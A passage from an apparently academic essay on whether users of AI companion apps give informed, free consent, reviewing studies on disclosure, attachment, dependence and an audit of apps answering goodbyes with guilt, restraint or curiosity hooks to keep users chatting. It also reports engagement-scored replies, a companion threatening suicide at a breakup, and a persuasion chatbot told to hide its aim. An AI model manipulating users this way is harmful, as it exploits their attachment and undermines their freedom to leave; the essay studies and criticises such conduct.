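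The participants' opinions of the campaign matter most for consent. People who knew the chatbot's aim found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for organisations that used them. What people accept without knowing the aim is therefore a poor guide to what they would accept if they knew it. The change was modest, though, and informed participants still rated the methods' acceptability at around 4.5 on average on a seven-point scale, slightly above the midpoint, so disclosing an aim does not always lead people to refuse.

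The experiment studied political persuasion by an unfamiliar chatbot over a few minutes, not companionship. The participants had not asked anyone to change their minds, whereas Ana wants her lover to affect her and may read a disclosure about him charitably. The chatbot also used arguments, which people can resist by looking for flaws, but it is less clear how they would resist "I'll be so lonely". Ana might therefore get less protection from a disclosure than the participants did, or she might feel betrayed and react more strongly.

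Some uncertainties remain even for political chatbots. The disclosure covered the chatbot's aim, its method and its instruction to conceal the aim, so the experiment can't separate their effects. About a fifth of the people who saw the disclosure could not recall it correctly afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that the disclosure's effect may fade as people get used to such notices.

### The AI label and feelings of closeness

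*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) tested the label in a setting closer to companionship. German university students spent about 15 minutes exchanging answers to questions with an unfamiliar partner, a procedure psychologists use to make strangers feel close. The partner's answers were written in advance, some by people and some by a language model playing fictional students.

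The part of the research that tested labels used only personal questions. The researchers told some students that their partner was human and others that it was an AI, regardless of who had written the answers. Afterwards the students showed how close they felt by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, arranged by increasing overlap. The average was 4.17 for those who believed their partner was human and 3.72 for those who believed it was an AI. Even under the AI label, closeness had risen by about one picture since the start of the conversation.

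The label seems to have mattered here but not in the political experiment because the comparison groups held different beliefs. Kleinert and colleagues compared people who thought they were talking to a human with people who thought they were talking to an AI, while almost everyone in the political experiment knew it was an AI. Ana never thought her lover was human, so a label would not correct a false belief. The finding that applies to her is that people who knew from the start that they were dealing with an AI still grew closer to it within 15 minutes.

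Another part of the research suggests how this happens. All the students in it believed their partner was human. When the questions were personal, they felt closer to the AI's characters than to the real people. The AI's answers contained more self-disclosure, measured by words about oneself, emotions and social life, and students felt closer to partners who disclosed more. In a three-week study, Smith and colleagues varied how much a chatbot confided in people. When it confided more, people confided more in return and felt more intimacy. A companion can therefore get a user to open up by sharing invented secrets. Ana may know that her lover's childhood is invented without knowing that such confidences can lead her to confide more and feel closer to him.

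No experiment yet seems to have tracked what companion users do after an intent disclosure. A company could easily run one by telling half of its new users what it had tuned the characters to do. Over several months, it could then compare how often users in each group stayed online after saying goodnight, and whether they thought the app had treated them fairly.

### What Ana would need to be told

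Ana needs to know the facts that would change what she agrees to or how she interprets what the character says. She doesn't need to understand how a language model works, just as patients can consent to an anaesthetic without understanding its chemistry.

A user must also know what the company has tuned the character to increase. Microsoft judges its companion XiaoIce by the number of conversational turns per session, which, according to Smith and colleagues, rose from five in the first generation to 23 in the sixth. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* that developers also train models on which replies people prefer, which can make a model too agreeable. A participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* turned to her companion more often because she could count on him to agree with her. If Ana's lover takes her side in a quarrel with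 her friend Marta, Ana should know that his training made him likely to do so whatever Marta had done.

She also needs to know how the app uses its memory. Another participant in that study found that her companion would mention small details from days earlier, and she took this as a sign that he cared about her. The app had stored the details and given them back to the model. This is weak evidence of care, though the moment can still have value for her. Ana would want to know what the app keeps, who can read it, whether she can delete it, and whether the app uses it to word its pleas. In WUWM (2026), the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and a colleague point out that what people confide in a chatbot isn't protected the way a conversation with a doctor or a lawyer is.

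Knowing how the company makes money gives Ana a reason to be sceptical at particular moments. She probably assumes that the company wants her money. She is less likely to know whether her lover's behaviour changes when her subscription is about to lapse, or whether the app withholds deeper conversations unless she pays. Smith and colleagues note that some apps reserve longer or more complex conversations for subscribers.

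The risks are harder to state accurately because the evidence is mixed. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which found that chatting with a bot may leave people lonelier. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial with 296 students in which texting a randomly chosen student reduced loneliness, but a supportive chatbot helped no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal. But Smith and colleagues cite a week-long study in which people felt less lonely after each 15-minute chat. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial with 183 people that found no overall effect on loneliness compared with playing word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more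 habit-forming than the companion.

A company could fairly tell a user that many people feel better after a chat, that nobody has shown that companions relieve loneliness in the long term, and that some users become emotionally dependent. Emotional dependence means relying on a companion so much that being without it is distressing and stopping is hard. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) found that people who had grown used to a companion's attention could be hurt when its behaviour changed.

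Such changes are common because companies keep updating their models. *Chatbots’ Empathetic Conversations and Responses* describes Replika users who felt sad after an update because their companion seemed to have become someone else, a feeling they called "Post-update Blues". Ana should know in advance that the company can alter or withdraw her lover. Updates also make old disclosures unreliable, since a description of his behaviour that was accurate in March may be wrong by June. Li and colleagues suggest that companies publish logs, written for users, of changes that affect safety.

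A short notice could cover all of this. Before Ana chose a character, the company could tell her that it trains its characters to be agreeable and to keep conversations going, and that they may ask her to stay when she says goodbye. It could also tell her that it stores what she tells them, earns more if she renews, and may change the characters. Even if the pleas to stay came from training data and not from a decision, the company could test how often its characters make them and tell her, because knowing what the app will do to her matters more for consent than knowing whose idea it was.

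### What apps tell their users

The messages users are most likely to see contain little of what they need to know. Character.AI's notice that everything its characters say is made up combines an identity disclosure with a warning about truth, but it does not explain what the company wants the characters to achieve. ChatGPT users see a warning that it can make mistakes. The Oxford Uehiro blog expresses doubt that this is enough to stop people from treating the chatbot as human, and the warning does not help users understand why a character sounds hurt. Manoli and colleagues note that ChatGPT's developers also caution against emotional reliance, which at least identifies a risk.

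Advertising can leave users less informed than if they had read nothing. Replika's website promises a companion that is "Always on your side". A user who believes this literally will think she already knows whose interests the app serves. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that words such as "compassionate" and "empathetic" may lead people to overestimate the therapeutic support a chatbot can give.

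Terms of service and privacy policies may cover data and payments in more detail, but few people learn from these documents how a character will treat them. A company that wanted to rely on Ana's consent could check whether she understood the notice by asking her a question or two at sign-up, as researchers sometimes do with volunteers.

Someone outside the company would also have to check that the notice was true. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that an intent disclosure depends on what the company reports, which they see as a reason to make such disclosures binding and auditable. Most current legal disclosure duties concern identity rather than intent.

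Premise 2 is therefore true of Ana in case A, where she wrote the jealous scene herself, and false in case C, where the company chose the line to keep her online and did not tell her. In case B she knows her lover will be jealous, because she asked for it, but not whether the company has made him more jealous at bedtime.

### Influence that works in the open

A defender of companion apps could reply that consent can be informed even if knowing about an effect doesn't stop it. In Cohen's example, patients improve on pills they know to be placebos, and few people would say their doctor wrongs them. Ana's comfort may be equally acceptable if she feels loved while knowing that a program generates the loving words.

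People can take comfort in a chatbot even when they know what it is. Smith and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who shared good news with a partner they knew was a chatbot felt about as connected and happy as those who shared it with a human. Consent can count even if the information doesn't change how people feel, just as a patient who stays calm after hearing the risks of an operation is still informed.

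The same is true of the 6.3-point shift that the political chatbot still produced in people who knew its aim. It gave them facts and arguments, and changing your mind because of a good argument isn't harmful. But some of those facts may have been wrong. In an earlier experiment that gave the same persuasion instructions to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, only 62% of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78% under other instructions.

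The placebo works openly, but it is also acceptable because the patient wants relief, the pill provides it, and the doctor has explained what it is for. In case C, Ana knows about the comfort the character provides and wants it, but the character also makes a plea that serves someone else's purpose. That plea is more like the hypnotist's suggestion to book extra appointments. Telling Ana that the character is software leaves out the fact she most needs to know, which is whose purpose the plea serves.

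Influence can shrink when people learn its aim even if it wasn't manipulative, because suspicion can lead people to dismiss a sound argument. Some of the participants who read the instructions may have done so. But a company that expects to lose half its influence by stating its purpose has a strong reason to keep quiet about it, so it is a poor judge of whether its users need to know.

### The dispute over reminders

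Another reply is that telling people the truth about their companions can hurt them. New York and California require chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. In a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that such reminders may not work and may do harm.

UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* notes that people in relationships with chatbots already know what they are talking to and become attached anyway. Reminders might even strengthen the attachment. People often confide in a chatbot precisely because it isn't human and won't judge or mock them, and confiding makes them feel closer to it. The piece also describes a "bittersweet paradox", in which users draw support from a companion and are sad that it is not a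 person. It warns that telling an isolated person that their one source of support isn't human could make them feel more alone and, in the most extreme cases, might contribute to suicidal thoughts.

The evidence for these harms is indirect because it comes from what people say about their companions, not from trials in which some users received reminders and others did not. The evidence on whether people confide less in an AI is also mixed. Students in Kleinert and colleagues' study wrote shorter answers when they believed their partner was an AI, but Smith and colleagues cite an experiment in which people told equally intimate secrets to a chatbot and to a human. Someone who sought out a chatbot because it wouldn't judge them might react differently from a student in a study. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo do not oppose all reminders, and according to Michigan State University (2026) they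 want researchers to find the best wording.

Li and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. They suggest that if telling people once does not prevent attachment, disclosure may have to be ongoing and fitted to the context. The two-step explanation of attachment suggests why this is hard to settle. If lonely users are the ones who skip the step of reflecting that they are talking to a machine, a reminder could help them most but is also most likely to hurt them. The form of the reminder may also matter. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found that standardised responses could spoil the sense of authenticity users wanted, and a stock message in the middle of a painful conversation could easily do that.

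Consent doesn't require most of these reminders. Lawmakers want the reminders in order to reduce attachment, but consent requires only that users understand what they are agreeing to. If Ana can say that her lover is an AI whenever someone asks, hearing it again every few hours does not make her better informed. She would learn more from one clear account of what the company has tuned the AI to do, kept up to date and available whenever she wanted to reread it.

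That account could hurt her too, perhaps more than a reminder that he is software. It would hurt least on the first day, before she was attached to him. If she learns only in the sixth month that the company tuned his pleas to keep her online, her distress suggests that she would have wanted to know before she began, so it is not a good argument for having kept it from her. Her distress is a reason to choose the moment carefully, and not to tell her right after she has written that she has nobody else to talk to.

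## Pressure on users who try to leave

Premise 3 of the argument from consent is that users agree to the influence freely and can stop. Ana can stop in the sense that she can close the app whenever she likes, but she may first have to resist something the app does to keep her.

### Why consent needs a way out

Consent to a single act, such as an injection, only has to last until the act is over. Ana agreed to something that continued for weeks, and in the first week she could not have known how she would feel in the sixth. Her original agreement still counts in the sixth week largely because she could have withdrawn it. This is why medical researchers tell volunteers that they may leave at any point without giving a reason. A researcher who answered "I'd like to stop now" with "After everything I've done for you?" would be breaking that promise, even if the volunteer left anyway.

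Easy withdrawal also helps show whether a user still consents. A company cannot ask Ana every evening whether she still agrees, so it takes her continued use as a sign that she does. That is reasonable only if leaving is easy. If the app makes leaving unpleasant, she may still be chatting at half past midnight only because it is hard to stop.

Consent can be valid even when it is hard to withdraw. A tandem skydiver can't back out halfway down, but that is because of gravity, not anything the instructor did to trap her. A chat can end after any message, so if leaving is hard, someone or something has made it hard.

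A user who says goodbye withdraws very little consent, since they are ending the chat and not the roleplay relationship, and they may well want the companion to act jealous again tomorrow. But a goodbye is normally the clearest withdrawal a companion user gives, because the user has said they are leaving, while silence may only be a pause. In Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025), Julian De Freitas calls the goodbye a "voluntary signal" and says that companies whose apps earn money from engagement will be tempted to use it to delay the user. Only about 11% to 20% of users said goodbye before leaving, depending on the data set, but on some apps more than half did so after longer conversations. Pleas to stay therefore mostly reach people who have been chatting for a while and are polite to the companion.

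### How the apps answer a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. Simulated users exchanged four rounds of messages with a chatbot and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, 1,200 in all, and two people independently judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

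Five of the apps gave manipulative replies, at rates of 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4%. The wellness app Flourish gave none, which shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. Including it lowers the average to about 31%. Flourish differs from the others in more than its business model, so its result can't show that commercial pressure caused the manipulative replies.

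The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. A chatbot might suggest that the user was leaving too soon, imply that it would suffer if she left, or press her with questions. It might tempt her to stay with something she would miss, such as a selfie it had just taken. Some chatbots wrote as if they were physically holding the user back, and a few ignored her goodbye and kept talking.

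This definition of manipulation is broad. The most common category includes "You're leaving already?", which a host might say to a guest without manipulating anyone. The replies most like the one Ana receives, which suggest the companion would be hurt if the user left, made up about a fifth of the manipulative replies and followed roughly 8% of all farewells on the five apps.

The audit also mixes Ana's case B, where she had asked for a jealous character, with case C, where she had not. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and some creators may have wanted their characters to be possessive. But the simulated users had not asked for possessiveness, and they had known the characters for only four messages.

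### Staying after saying goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work in an experiment with 1,161 American adults. They told participants they would be talking to an AI companion, which was called Jessie and ran on GPT-4. After 15 minutes, each participant chose one of three farewell messages to send. Jessie answered with either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative lines taken from the audit. Participants could then use a prominent button to end the chat at once, or continue for up to ten more minutes.

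All five lines kept people chatting longer than the plain goodbye did. The table shows these results and how common each tactic was in the audit. The last column comes from a later experiment on what people thought of the lines.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards (average) | Seconds spent afterwards (average) | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
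|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Curiosity hook ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical restraint ("No, you're not going") | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond ("You're just going to leave?") | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Companion would be hurt ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
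| Ignoring the goodbye | 3.2% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. The curiosity hook raised the number of messages by more than 14 times the control figure, and most reports of the research repeat that multiple. In absolute terms, the hook added between three and four messages and less than a minute and a half to the conversation.

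After the chat, participants rated how angry, curious, guilty and entertained they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. De Freitas and colleagues used these ratings to estimate which feelings accounted for the extra messages. Curiosity explained much of the hook's effect. Anger helped explain the extra messages after all five lines. It did not help explain the extra time, probably because angry people wrote a quick retort and left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effects.

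The finding on enjoyment counts against the defence that people stay on the apps because they are having a good time. The finding on guilt is less informative, because the researchers had doubted that a single short chat would produce much guilt, which people usually feel towards those they are close to. Ana has known her lover for weeks, so guilt could affect her much more than it affected strangers talking to Jessie.

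The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people sent at least one more message. In about 43% of them, the person answered politely, and some reassured Jessie or offered to come back later that evening. Even the line about grabbing the user's arm got polite replies. By contrast, one participant told Jessie, "you're going to stop existing lol", so that person plainly knew Jessie was an AI and still stopped to answer.

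People are polite to machines outside companion apps too. *Everything Counts* (2025) includes a transcript in which a visitor says goodbye to a robot and the robot asks whether he has to leave. He apologises and says he has to go. The question was mild, and probably nobody designed it to keep him there, but it still gave him something to answer.

That suggests a weakness in the experiment. The plain goodbye ended the conversation, while every manipulative line gave users something to answer. A friendly question such as "Any plans for tomorrow?" might also have drawn another message or two. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the effect came from manipulation and how much from ordinary politeness.

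The participants were also strangers to Jessie, and the researchers paid them. Pay can't explain the differences between the groups, because everyone was paid on the same terms. A more serious problem for the question of consent is that participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so some may not have wanted to leave. But in about three-quarters of the conversations the researchers read, the person repeated that they were going, so they apparently did want to leave even though they kept replying.

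The participants were adults who knew they were talking to an AI and could leave, and nobody stopped them. After a 15-minute conversation, one line of text was still enough to delay many of them, though all had left within ten minutes. The experiment did not compare people who knew these things with people who didn't, so it can't show that knowledge makes no difference. But it matters for premise 3 because it shows that knowledge isn't enough to ensure that people leave once they say goodbye.

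### The length of the chat and the user's later judgment

A second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested whether the curiosity hook needs a longer chat to work. Half the participants chatted for five minutes and half for 15. The hook kept both groups online equally well, and again it raised their curiosity but not their enjoyment. The same team ran this study, so it is only a partial replication, but it used a new sample chosen to represent the American population.

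The length of a relationship may still matter. The experiment compared five minutes of interaction with 15, so it doesn't show whether months would make a difference. It also tested only the hook, and people can be curious about even a stranger's unfinished sentence. The effect of a line like "I'll be so lonely" may depend much more on who says it.

De Freitas and colleagues then asked 1,137 other people to imagine using an invented app, showed them one farewell exchange and asked what they thought. The lines about restraint and hurt feelings drew the worst reactions. People who read them were much more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others about it, and more likely to think the company deserved to be sued. The curiosity hook did no worse than a plain goodbye on any of these measures.

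This suggests that users will leave over the ugliest tactics, which might reassure companies. But the tactic that kept people longest was also the one they minded least. In Karpas's *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026), De Freitas says that people are not very good at detecting manipulation when an app uses such a hook. That is slightly too strong, because readers in his own experiment rated the hook as more manipulative than a plain goodbye, though apparently not manipulative enough to hold against the company.

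A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence of consent. Perhaps people don't complain about the hook because a delay of a minute and a half on one evening is mostly harmless, but the delays could add up over many evenings.

### Where the lines come from

None of these experiments shows that a company chose its characters' farewells, and the audit gives a small reason to doubt it. If companies had tested farewells one by one and kept the most effective ones, curiosity hooks should have been the most common tactic, but they made up less than a sixth of the manipulative replies.

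A chatbot can also plead with users to stay without anyone having written the pleas. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that the company behind Chai tested on its app. A language model that the company had further trained on novels wrote several possible replies to each message. A second model, trained on millions of real conversations, scored the replies, and the app sent the highest-scoring one. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back at all and as unengaging otherwise.

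If a companion app scores replies by whether the user sends another message, a plea to stay counts as a success even when the user only answers "stop it", while "Sleep well" counts as a failure if the user then goes to sleep. In live tests, scoring replies for engagement made conversations up to 70% longer.

Irvine and colleagues do not discuss farewells, however, and of the five apps that gave manipulative replies in the audit two years later, Chai did so least often. Either the company had changed its system by then, or the scoring rule does less than one would expect to encourage replies that pressure users to stay.

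Companies still train chatbots for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a model that its developers optimised for "social engagement" on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. With one version, the developers noticed that their scoring model gave the replies higher scores while real users engaged less, and they set a limit to prevent this from happening again. A team that monitors engagement this closely could also count how often its characters try to keep users talking after they say goodbye, and companies have had good reason to check this since the audit appeared in 2025.

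No other team appears to have repeated the farewell audit, but later studies of ordinary conversation point in a similar direction. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, analysed about 47,000 turns of real conversations and found that when users were vulnerable, Replika consistently asked questions and stayed present. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested Replika with simulated users and found that it expressed curiosity more often than any other emotion, which seemed to keep the conversation going. Asking a lonely person questions can also be kind. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after either side expressed romantic interest, conversations lasted more than twice as long on average. This is a correlation, and people who want a long chat may be more likely to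 flirt.

### Leaving for good

There is less evidence about users ending a relationship with an AI companion than about users ending a single chat. The best evidence comes from *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, which reports interviews with 16 people who had begun romances with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats. Unlike the farewell experiments, the study covers real users who were attached to their companions, but the sample is small and participants chose which conversations to share.

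One woman decided to delete her companion after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but the farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything". Another participant tried to give up the app Kindroid but went back because its animated characters were so lifelike. A third had left the chat and was visiting her human boyfriend when her companion sent notifications to her phone asking why she was with him.

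In the most serious case, a woman chose a character that another user had based on a figure from a novel. She did not know the book, and at first the character seemed to be a gentleman. He became insulting and controlling, and threatened to kill himself when she tried to break up with him. She knew he wasn't real, but the threat frightened her so much that she was afraid to try another AI relationship.

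She did leave, so she was technically able to withdraw her consent, but not without difficulty. The researchers recommend that companions accept a breakup gracefully, though a character could still be sad. According to *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), no major companion platform has built a deliberate ending for these relationships.

### Asking for the plea in advance

In case C, Ana has not asked for anything like the plea, and the company uses her goodbye as an opportunity to change her mind. Her agreement to use the app can't cover this, because she ends that agreement by leaving, and the plea is meant to keep her from leaving. It doesn't matter much whether the plea succeeds, since the company has used her goodbye this way even if she puts the phone down at once.

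Choosing a character isn't enough for informed consent. The woman with the character from the novel picked him without knowing what he would do when she tried to leave. In case B, the company can say that the user asked for a jealous lover and that jealous lovers don't like goodbyes, but even a user who reads the word "jealous" in a description may expect scenes about rivals, not an argument at bedtime.

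By the third week, Ana knows from experience that her companion will plead with her to stay when she says goodnight, and she has not changed his settings. That is some evidence that she accepts the pleas, but the time she spends online after them is not, because the pleas kept her there.

Permission would be clearest if the app asked Ana separately, outside the story, whether the character may try to change her mind when she says she is leaving. This setting would be off by default. Ana might well turn it on, since some people would enjoy a lover who hates to see them go. She would then have asked for the plea itself, not just for a personality that might produce it.

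Even with such permission, the companion should let Ana leave if she insists. When the runner asks her friend to ignore her excuses on cold mornings, she wants the friend to override her later wishes. A writer might similarly ask a companion to keep her at her desk until ten, and the companion could fairly object if she said goodbye at nine. But Ana wants the plea because it is romantic, and hearing it once gives her that, so nothing she asked for requires her to lose an hour's sleep.

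If she has turned the setting on, her lover may say, "Don't go, I'll be so lonely." If she says goodnight again, he should say goodnight too. This would take very little away from the story, and a second goodbye isn't hard to detect, since most of the people who kept writing to Jessie said a second time that they were leaving.

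## Emotional dependence and consent over time

Suppose Ana's AI lover just answers "Sleep well" whenever she says goodnight, and the company has not tuned him to keep her online. In the sixth month she is still chatting until one in the morning most nights. Nobody is pressuring her. But premise 3 of the argument from consent includes the claim that users agree freely, and Ana may have done so in the first week and no longer be doing so now. She was a competent adult who understood the app when she began, so any change has happened in her since then.

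### Attachment, habit and dependence

In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, Julian De Freitas lists four signs that psychologists recognise of attachment, or an emotional bond: trying to stay close to someone, suffering when separated from them, turning to them for comfort, and drawing enough security from them to get on with the rest of life. De Freitas thinks users of AI companions show all four, though the evidence for the last is tentative. In one survey he cites, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member.

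A habit is something a person does routinely without deciding to each time. If Ana opens the app every night after brushing her teeth, she has a habit, which she might easily drop on holiday. She is emotionally dependent only if being without the companion distresses her and she finds it hard to stop. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, similarly reserve "problematic" for use that a person has difficulty regulating and that interferes with other parts of life. They repeat an older warning against treating frequent use as a problem in itself, since heavy users may have good reasons and be in full control.

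Attachment gives Ana a reason to keep chatting, and she can act on it freely. Habit makes her continued use weaker evidence that she still agrees, because she may not have thought about whether to continue for weeks. Dependence is the main threat to premise 3, because a dependent user who decides to stop may fail.

Habit may do more than attachment to keep people on an app. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult Character.AI users in the United States and reached 439 of them again about a year later. About a quarter of those 439 (108 people) had stopped using the app. People who had made the chats a larger part of their daily lives were more likely to have continued. Using the app mainly for companionship, or confiding in it more, made no clear difference. However, the heaviest users were less likely to answer the second survey, so the results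 may miss some of those who found it hardest to leave.

Dependence could weaken Ana's consent by making it hard for her to stop, by biasing her judgment of the companion, or by creating the preferences that lead her to agree to continue.

### When stopping becomes costly

*Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality* (Bhat, 2025) reports an anonymous survey of 344 Character.AI users, conducted in January 2025. One respondent had deleted the app three times and kept reinstalling it. Another felt guilty about leaving because it seemed like "abandoning someone". Bhat placed 265 respondents (77%) under a theme of lost control and addictive behaviour.

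We can infer little about users in general from that percentage. Bhat recruited respondents on two Reddit forums, one of them for people trying to recover from using Character.AI, and was the only person who coded the answers. Bhat also did not ask for ages, so some respondents may have been children, whereas premise 3 is about competent adults.

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, used a language model to sort 22,374 posts from the main Character.AI forum. The model labelled 4,432 posts, about 20%, as showing emotional attachment. These included gratitude for help through a dark time, grief over a deleted character, and a student's account of failing at school because of an "addiction". The model probably labelled too many posts. In a test sample of 400, it found emotional outcomes in 74, while the researchers found them in 33. Attachment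 is clearly a common topic on the forum, but the posts can't show how many users are dependent.

Users find it hard to stop partly because they are concerned for the companion. De Freitas argues that people have one set of motives for seeking care and another for giving it, and that a companion that expresses needs appeals to both. Leaving it means losing a source of comfort and also abandoning someone who seems to need help. A woman in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* told her companion every morning that she loved him. He would then repeatedly ask whether she really did, or was only there because he met some need of hers. De Freitas predicts that such appeals will work better on users who are more attached, but this still needs testing.

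In February 2023, Replika removed erotic roleplay from its app. Users kept their accounts and their companions' names, but according to *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), some concluded from the changed behaviour that the companion was no longer the same being. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) compared Reddit posts from before and after the change. Afterwards, users wrote more about sadness, loss and poor mental health, mentioned refunds more often, and directed anger at the company. In a survey that De Freitas describes, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they used, though less than a pet.

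This grief is good evidence that the users were attached, but not that they had been staying against their will, since people also grieve when a happy marriage ends. It also shows how weak a dependent user's bargaining position is. If Ana can't bear to lose her lover, she may accept almost any change to his price or behaviour, and her agreement to the new terms will mean much less than her agreement on the first day.

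Still, having something to lose by stopping does not always make the choice to continue less free. If Ana enjoys her evenings with the lover, she would lose something good by giving them up, just as she would lose her salary by leaving a job. Her position is different if stopping would leave her worse off than if she had never started, perhaps because she can no longer sleep without a chat or has lost touch with her friends. She is then partly like a smoker who lights a cigarette to relieve the craving that earlier cigarettes caused. Trials can help show how often companions put people in this position.

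### What a month of chatting does

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked, which made nine groups. Participants chose how long to continue after the first five minutes each day. The table separates what the researchers assigned from what participants chose.

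| Difference between participants | How it arose | Emotional dependence | Problematic use | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice instead of text | Random assignment | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Personal topics instead of a free choice | Random assignment | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| More time per day | Participants' own choice | Higher | Higher | Higher |

The last row shows only a correlation. Long chats may make people lonely and dependent, or people who are already lonely and dependent may chat for longer. The first two rows are better evidence of cause, but they also need some caution. Fang and colleagues compared the groups as if everyone had chatted for equally long, even though the voices led people to chat for longer. The advantages of voice also shrank among the heaviest users.

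The differences between assigned groups were all small, and the participants were not very dependent to begin with. After a week they averaged 1.45 on a dependence scale from 1 to 5, and they chatted for just over five minutes a day. Someone who spends two hours a night with an AI lover could react quite differently. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether chatting itself made people more or less lonely.

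*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closer to studying companionship. The researchers adjusted the internal workings of a language model to produce five versions, whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm, emotional and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

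Kirk and colleagues borrowed a distinction from addiction research between liking something (enjoying it) and wanting it (being drawn to seek it out or continue it). The two usually go together, but people can come to want something more while enjoying it less.

In the trial's first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions of the AI 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was only four points. Over the same month, people became sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. These versions also made people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The researchers classed 23% of all participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less.

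Some people showed this pattern with the cold versions too, so that figure is less alarming than it sounds. A relationship-seeking version produced one extra case for every 23 people, a difference of about four percentage points. When people also discussed emotional topics, it produced one extra case for every 11. "Wanting" here meant feeling sad when a conversation ended, which is far from being unable to stop. Most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access.

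People's liking for a companion declines over time, and they choose it when it appeals to them most, so Ana's first week gave her a poor idea of what she was agreeing to for the sixth month. The relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood just after a chat but made no measurable difference to their emotional or social health after a month.

Suh and colleagues followed far fewer people for longer. Their 114 participants had taken part in a five-week experiment in which some talked to a chatbot every day about emotional matters. The experiment increased attachment but did not measurably increase dependence, which is another reason to treat the two as distinct. A year later, people who had started with stronger motives for using AI reported more problematic use. Using AI to manage feelings accounted for more of this link than frequency of use did.

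The questions may have produced part of that result, because the scale for problematic use also asks whether people turn to AI to relieve anxiety or helplessness. The researchers left out the scale's question about failed attempts to cut down, which would have been the most useful one for premise 3, because another part of the survey covered something similar.

Of the personal characteristics examined, only age reliably predicted problematic use. Loneliness, mental health and impulsiveness did not, although a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 114. If these traits really are poor predictors, a competent adult can't easily foresee becoming dependent, and Ana couldn't tell from a general warning whether it would happen to her.

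### Relief from loneliness

Companions also relieve loneliness, at least for a while. In the experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), talking to a companion helped about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. Feeling heard explained more of the relief than how well the chatbot handled the conversation did. The relief did not build up over a week of daily chats.

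De Freitas also describes a six-week study in which university students who used a wellness companion became less lonely than those who did not, and felt more connected to their university. The two- to four-week trials described earlier, with French adults and with students, had much less encouraging results. Results may depend on the kind of companion and on what researchers compare it with.

The chat gives Ana real but temporary relief, which is a sensible reason to come back every night. People put on glasses every morning to see better, and nobody thinks they have lost control. Knowing whether Ana skips the chat when a friend invites her out would be more informative than counting her sessions, which would not distinguish her from someone who can't stop.

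The longer-term evidence is less favourable but hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues found that people who kept up heavier social use of Character.AI for a year had slightly lower wellbeing, mainly because they spent less time with others in person. But the researchers measured time with others only in the second survey, when they also measured final wellbeing. The app may have taken time away from friends, or people who were already unhappy may have gone out less and chatted more.

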